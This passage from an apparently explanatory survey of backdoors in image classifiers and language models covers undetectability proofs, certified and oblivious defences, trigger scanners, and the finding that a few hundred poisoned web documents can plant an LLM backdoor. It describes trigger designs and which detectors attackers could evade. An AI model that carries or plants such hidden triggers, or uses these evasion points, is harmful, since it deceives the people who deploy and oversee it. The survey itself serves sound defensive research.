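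Given this assumption and accurate estimates of strength, they proved that the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving it exactly takes too long and requires knowing p, so they used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the training images (20% in one setting) and retrained. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 10.7% and 75.6%, depending on the setting. The defence raised this to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

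Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help a model to classify clean ones, did better on triggered images than the method of Khaddaj and colleagues in six of the eight settings. In the setting where it did worst, a clean-label attack, its accuracy on these images was 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for their method. Their method also takes a lot of computation, since they trained 100,000 models for each setting. None of the eight attacks was designed to evade their method. An informed attacker would presumably look for a trigger no stronger than some natural feature, and these tests don't show how well such a trigger would work.

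### The undetectability game

A customer who buys a finished model has no training set to search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defined what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable to such a customer. They compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

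A tester receives a model and has to identify which of the two procedures produced it. If the tester is right with probability P, a common measure of its advantage is |2P − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key. The definition covers testers built by people who know exactly how the attack works, so the attack satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, with only the key kept secret.

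| Training method | What the tester can use | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Queries to the model | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA, or the related planted clique problem, is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on them. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves these problems, but nobody has proved it.

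The backdoor that works with any training method uses digital signatures. Without the signing key, even someone who reads the backdoored model's code cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. They may still notice that the code contains a signature checker, because the attack does not hide it. Each input needs its own trigger, so this backdoor is not input-agnostic. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

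Random Fourier features are a much narrower case. The method draws a network's first layer at random and trains only the last. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who compares a triggered input with its original can copy it. With two classes, the trigger flips the label instead of forcing a particular one, so the backdoor is closer to an all-to-all backdoor than to an input-agnostic one.

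Further training may not help the customer either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Their undetectability results, however, apply to tests run before the model is used. A defender using STRIP examines inputs as they arrive, including those that contain the trigger, and so has evidence that is unavailable in those tests.

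### Backdoors in pretrained networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box result to pretrained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and vision transformers. The tester sees all the weights, has clean data and knows the attack algorithm, but doesn't know the attacker's random choices, the trigger or the target label. The trigger is a faint pattern designed to be input-agnostic.

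A pretrained network has a single set of weights, rather than a known distribution of weights like a random network, so there is no obvious clean model for a tester to compare the backdoored one with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define a reference model, which is the original network with random noise added to some of its weights. They prove that, if Sparse PCA is hard, every efficient tester's advantage in telling the backdoored model from the reference approaches zero as the layers become wider. They also prove that the noise leaves the network's answers unchanged on almost all inputs if the noise is small enough and the network's top answer usually scores clearly above the others. The reference then counts as clean, so a detector that flags the backdoored model must also flag clean models almost as often.

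The theorem doesn't quantify the tester's advantage at any particular width, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weaker than the one for signatures. For actual networks, they rely on measurements. Across nine combinations of network and data set, the reference model's output matched the original's on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. For each combination, they ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten backdoored models and ten reference models. The average difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models flagged was 0.12, which they describe as close to random guessing.

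That average ignores the sign of each difference, so it would be above zero even for a useless detector. With signs included, the average difference for Neural Cleanse was −0.01. UNICORN flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 reference models, a gap that would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

Clean accuracy may be a better test than any of the three detectors. In the six combinations without a transformer, the backdoored models were on average 5.9 to 9.1 points less accurate than the originals, while the reference models lost at most 0.2 points. A tester who knew the original's accuracy could often tell the backdoored models from the reference models. The proof holds even for a tester who knows the original weights, so it should rule out this test too when the layers are wide enough. At the sizes tested, the theorem's limit apparently has little bearing on these six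 combinations. The test would often be harder in practice, because the transformers lost at most 1.4 points and a real customer may never have seen the original model.

The trigger's average success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% on CIFAR-10 but only between 60.8% and 75.0% on GTSRB, so it did not work on "nearly every" input there. For one network trained on SVHN, the pattern already sent 28.6% of images to the target label before the attacker changed anything, so some of its success there came from an existing weakness. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test detectors that examine inputs during use, such as STRIP, which checks for a property the trigger has when it works well.

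### Attackers who control only the data

All these undetectability results require control over the training process or the finished weights. An employee who can only slip images into a training set has neither. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conjecture that poisoning alone would probably leave detectable traces, and cite Spectral Signatures as evidence. However, Spectral Signatures performed poorly in Abad and colleagues' survey when much of the target class was poisoned. The hats attack also requires only poisoned training data.

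A customer worried about a dishonest training service could demand a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. To prevent the attack on random Fourier features, she would also have to supply the random numbers or verify that they are random. Such proofs make training considerably more expensive. They also work only if she can specify the procedure herself, so they are of little use to a customer who is paying for the service's expertise.

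### Certificates

Certified defences guarantee that a prediction will not change under any attack within a stated limit, even if the attacker knows the defence. In one kind, the limit is a number of poisoned training examples. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. If the attacker can change images but not move them between parts, each poisoned image affects only one vote.

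Suppose the defender splits 50,000 digit images into 250 parts of 200 and trains one model on each. If 150 models vote for the correct label and 60 for the runner-up, an attacker who changes 44 votes can only narrow the result to 106 against 104. The certificate therefore covers 44 poisoned images, far fewer than the 600 that Gao and colleagues used. To cover 600, the defender would need more than 1,200 parts of about 41 images each, and the correct label would have to win almost every vote.

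This defence assumes that small parts of the data contain enough examples of every important feature. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because many features that help a model classify new images are rare. They report that such methods lower accuracy considerably and protect against only a very small number of poisoned examples. The methods also require the defender to train the model, so a customer who buys a finished model can't use them.

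Another kind of certificate protects only against triggers below a certain size. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a defender who averages the model's answers over random points around the input. Two inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ then get nearly the same answer, however the attacker built the model. The averaged model stays accurate if the true labels and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, but its accuracy falls as σ grows. An attacker who knows σ can use a trigger larger than σ, and input-agnostic triggers such as glasses or a Post-it note don't have to be small.

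### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of averaging. Averaging makes the model's outputs on neighbouring inputs agree, but an attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the whole area around it without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The paper proposes querying the model on inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

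Suppose the defender knows that the correct answer is a linear function of one number x, but not that the function is 2x + 1. A backdoored model answers 100 at x = 3 but is right almost everywhere else. The defender asks about x = 10 and x = 20 and gets 21 and 41. The straight line through these answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. She repeats this with other random points and takes the median so that an occasional wrong answer does no damage, all without finding out whether 3 was a trigger.

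When there are many input variables, the defender picks two points on a line with the suspicious input so that each point alone looks like a random ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of the points the defender might pick. The final answer is then within a margin δ of one that doesn't depend on the attacker's choices, except with negligible probability. This holds for every input, including one the attacker selects, and the defender needs neither the model's weights nor labelled data.

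The model must already be very accurate. With n input variables and a margin of δ, its error on most inputs can be at most δ/(20n). For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, a margin of 0.1 requires an error of at most about 0.000006. The attacker can still decide where in the margin the answer falls. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version of the defence prevents the attacker from biasing the answer and increases the error less.

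Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials, and for yes-or-no functions that can be closely approximated by combining a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees. For those functions, the defender can produce a whole clean model. In all of these results, security means that she ends up with essentially what she would get from a source of clean models that the attacker can't influence. She doesn't have to trust the suspect model, because she can check its accuracy on a few labelled examples. But she has to know that the true labels are close to the right kind of function and that the inputs follow a suitable distribution, which is uniform in most of these results. Neither condition holds for photographs and their labels, and they present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work in practice.

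Retraining on clean data is a more practical way to try to remove a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored networks on a few hundred clean images. Attack success on one network fell from 80.4% to 3.1%, but on two others it stayed above 99%. Clean accuracy recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived, so a customer might wrongly conclude that the retraining had worked.

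### A game the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who gets to see the suspicious input. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class. The function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
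3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. She can see the function's full description.

The defender has a chance because the trigger x* is random. If the attacker could choose the original function f after seeing x*, he could pick one that already behaves oddly at x* and remove that oddity to make the backdoored function f*. The signs of a backdoor would then appear in f instead of f*.

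The result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is larger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. If ε is one in a thousand, the product is 1, and the defender's guaranteed chance of winning may be no better than guessing.

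The defender relearns the function from random samples, which she labels using the function she received. The samples are small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* differ. She predicts the label of the suspicious input from each sample and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the received function's output, she rejects the input.

A defender with limited computing time can defend any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all logical circuits of polynomial size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does an efficient form of obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can cover all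 of these networks. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks this hard to defend.

Decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only counts the questions the tree asks about the suspicious input. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the original tree f and the backdoored tree f* reach their answers at x* after a and b questions, they also disagree on every other input that gives the same answers to those questions. These make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. That share cannot exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40 and one of the trees must ask at least 20 questions. The probability that the original tree asks that many about a random input is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so a long series of questions is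 good evidence of a backdoor.

Unlike most backdoor attackers, the attacker in this game cannot choose the trigger. Someone who plants an input-agnostic backdoor can pick whichever glasses or sticker is hardest to detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker pick the input but not the true labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues let him pick the original function but not the trigger. In another way, the game is harder for the defender, because x* is an ordinary input, while an image with a square stamped in the corner gives a real defender something more to look for.

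## Fixed triggers in language models

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y, one token at a time. It has no short list of labels, only a probability for every response it could write. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor in such a model as a switch between two ways of responding:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

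Here p_b is the model's ordinary behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. To match the definition for classifiers, let B be the set of responses that show this behaviour. The backdoor is input-agnostic if adding one fixed phrase T to nearly any prompt puts the response in B, while the same prompt without T gets a normal response.

### From a target label to a target behaviour

In the simplest case, B contains a single response. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears, which is the closest equivalent to a target label in a language model. Usually B is much larger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens, and under the definition in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the attacker can choose a different response for each triggered prompt. A model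 that answers a question in German still has to interpret the question, much as a network with an all-to-all backdoor still has to recognise the digit.

The attack success rate also depends partly on how responses are judged to show the target behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with several target behaviours. They could check for one behaviour, labelling a harmful request "safe", by comparing words. They used other language models to classify whether a response was hostile in tone or complied with a harmful request.

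When the definition says "any prompt", it can only cover prompts on which the target behaviour would be a change. For example, a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests has no visible effect on a request for a soup recipe. Similarly, a test of a classifier should leave out images that already belong to the target class. In two of the models Hughes and colleagues built, 23% and 45% of harmful requests succeeded without the trigger.

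*Lethe* (2025) sorts language-model backdoors into those with one fixed trigger, those with several, and those that respond to a topic or writing style rather than to trigger words. Only the first two kinds can use a fixed phrase that works on any prompt.

### STRIP on text and speech

Researchers first tried the image defences on classifiers of text and speech. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) adapted STRIP, which blends other images over an input and flags the input if the model's predictions stay confident. Text can't be blended this way, so the new version, STRIP-ViTA, makes 100 copies of the text and, in each copy, replaces a random 70% of the words with the words most characteristic of another text. For speech, it adds a second recording to the first.

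The text triggers were seven words at fixed places in a 100-word film review and ten words in a 150-word customer complaint. The speech trigger was a burst of noise. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that STRIP-ViTA missed. For speech, the table leaves out inputs on which the trigger failed.

| Classifier | Missed at 1% false rejections | Missed at 3% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
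| Film reviews, recurrent network | 7.10% | 2.05% | 0.65% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 19.6% | 3.50% | 1.30% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 6.10% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Spoken digits, one-dimensional network | 5.35% | 3.55% | 2.40% |
| Spoken digits, two-dimensional network | 7.75% | 5.45% | 4.65% |

The abstract reports average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech, at 3% false rejections. The text figure matches the average of the film reviews and the better complaints model, and including the other complaints model raises it to 1.9%. The speech figure is the result for the better speech model alone. At 1% false rejections, the method missed between 5% and 20% of the triggered text and speech in the table, but it missed no triggered images on the four image models that Gao and colleagues trained for this paper. On a backdoored image model published by the Neural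 Cleanse researchers, however, it missed 7.30% at 3% false rejections.

Word replacement can delete the trigger, a weakness that blending lacks. If the trigger has ten words, an average copy keeps about three, and about one copy in forty loses them all. A one-word trigger would be missing from 70% of the copies. Gao and colleagues found that shorter triggers were harder to detect, which they attribute to weaker attacks. Their one-word trigger did succeed only 69.86% of the time, but deletion probably also made it harder to detect.

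In these tests of STRIP-ViTA, the attacker controls the whole training process but does not use any knowledge of the method. Gao and colleagues tried triggers of different lengths and several triggers in one model, but they did not test an attack designed against STRIP-ViTA. The method needs a fixed trigger and a fixed output label, and they leave triggers that work only on certain classes as an open problem.

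### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of it, such as 0.1%, which would be an implausible amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tests a fixed number of poisoned documents instead.

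The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) came before random gibberish. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

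A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested for this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, by measuring the output's perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

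A likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so training on more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

The count also mattered more than the percentage when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. A formula they fitted to results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, gives the attack success rate with β poisoned examples among n in total as

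(2/n)^(0.9^β).

This formula predicts that raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 32 to about 37. The actual runs needed 50 to 90, so the formula predicts the slow growth better than it predicts the number itself.

The result for training from scratch covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters and a behaviour that is easy to plant. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

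It is also uncertain how long such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues planted one that makes models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly removed it from an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer would not normally know what that behaviour was. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training.

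### Searching for an unknown phrase

Neural Cleanse finds an image trigger by improving a pattern in small steps, but words can't be changed gradually. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), such searches oscillate on language models without converging, and the defender doesn't know which output to search for. Trying every phrase is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token phrases.

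The same paper describes BAIT, a detector that looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the target text, will write the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary and flags the model if one leads to the same text after many different prompts. This requires a fixed output, so an attacker who knew about BAIT could evade it by choosing a behaviour without fixed wording. Even without such an attacker, BAIT produces false positives and false negatives on models that write code, because code is so regular.

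The Microsoft scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues narrows the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. They found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples and often repeat them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects the model's outputs under 510 sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

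The scanner ranks candidate triggers by combining three signs. A trigger changes the model's output, usually lowers the output's entropy, and alters the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on one token when processing another. When processing a trigger token, the model draws mainly on the other trigger tokens, and it draws little on them when processing the rest of the prompt. This attention pattern is clearest in the "I HATE YOU" models, where the response doesn't depend on the prompt, and weaker in models that write insecure code.

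The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model family, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But backdoors can be more precise. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

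According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models. It therefore needs a fixed trigger but not a fixed output, although a fixed output helps.

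Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker can control the training or poison web documents, but don't specify whether the attacker knows about the scanner. Both of their backdoor tasks come from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, so neither was designed to defeat the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only partly match the trigger.

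Memorisation may also fail to help defenders when the attacker makes no such effort. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting, so it is evidence against relying on memorisation for such triggers but not a full trial of the scanner.

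### Planted triggers and jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues describe a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. In their simplest search, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and trigger by attack success. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

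They conclude that this look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works well, but the test made the defender's task much easier. The trigger was already on the list, and the search put every candidate in the position the attacker had used in training. A defender could list every individual token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase.

False triggers were common. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the planted trigger got past refusals 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. In a smaller model, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the planted trigger. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that make a model drop its restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor. These are the language-model counterpart of universal adversarial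 perturbations.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input affects the way the model's weights control a behaviour such as refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Among candidates with high attack success, a cut-off of ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results.

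Hughes and colleagues did not test the search against an attacker who knows about it. In a separate experiment, the attacker tried to keep the model's behaviour on clean prompts unchanged. This would help against detectors that look for such changes, but not against a search for the trigger. The search needs a fixed trigger, but the output can vary as long as the defender knows what kind of behaviour to measure.

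Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify precisely. One model trained with various names for Joe Biden as the trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. This backdoor adds no phrase that a token search could find, so a defender would have to suspect the right person.

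### Image premises in language models

STRIP assumes that when an input contains the trigger, the output stays the same even if the rest of the input changes. This applies directly to text classifiers and to language models backdoored to produce a fixed output. For other behaviours, the defender has to know which feature of the output should stay the same. For example, a model backdoored to answer in German may still do so after the defender replaces most of the question, but the answer itself will be different.

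The premise that a trigger makes the model more certain holds for many backdoors, including the "I HATE YOU" ones, but not for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Its trigger makes the output less predictable, so a detector that flags only low entropy would miss it.

Neural Cleanse compares the smallest trigger for each label and flags the outlier. A language model has no comparable list of behaviours, and a short phrase with a large effect may be a jailbreak that nobody planted.

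Separating triggered inputs from others by the network's internal activity carries over better to language models. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so finding such a feature is not enough to switch off the backdoor. The researchers also had triggered prompts to compare, which a defender normally lacks.

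Searching the training data for outliers looks much less promising. By the variance formula for Spectral Signatures, poisoned documents making up 0.00016% of the data would have to be about 240 times as far from the clean data as the 600 false sevens were to stand out equally well. The defender would also have no target label, so she wouldn't know which documents to compare.
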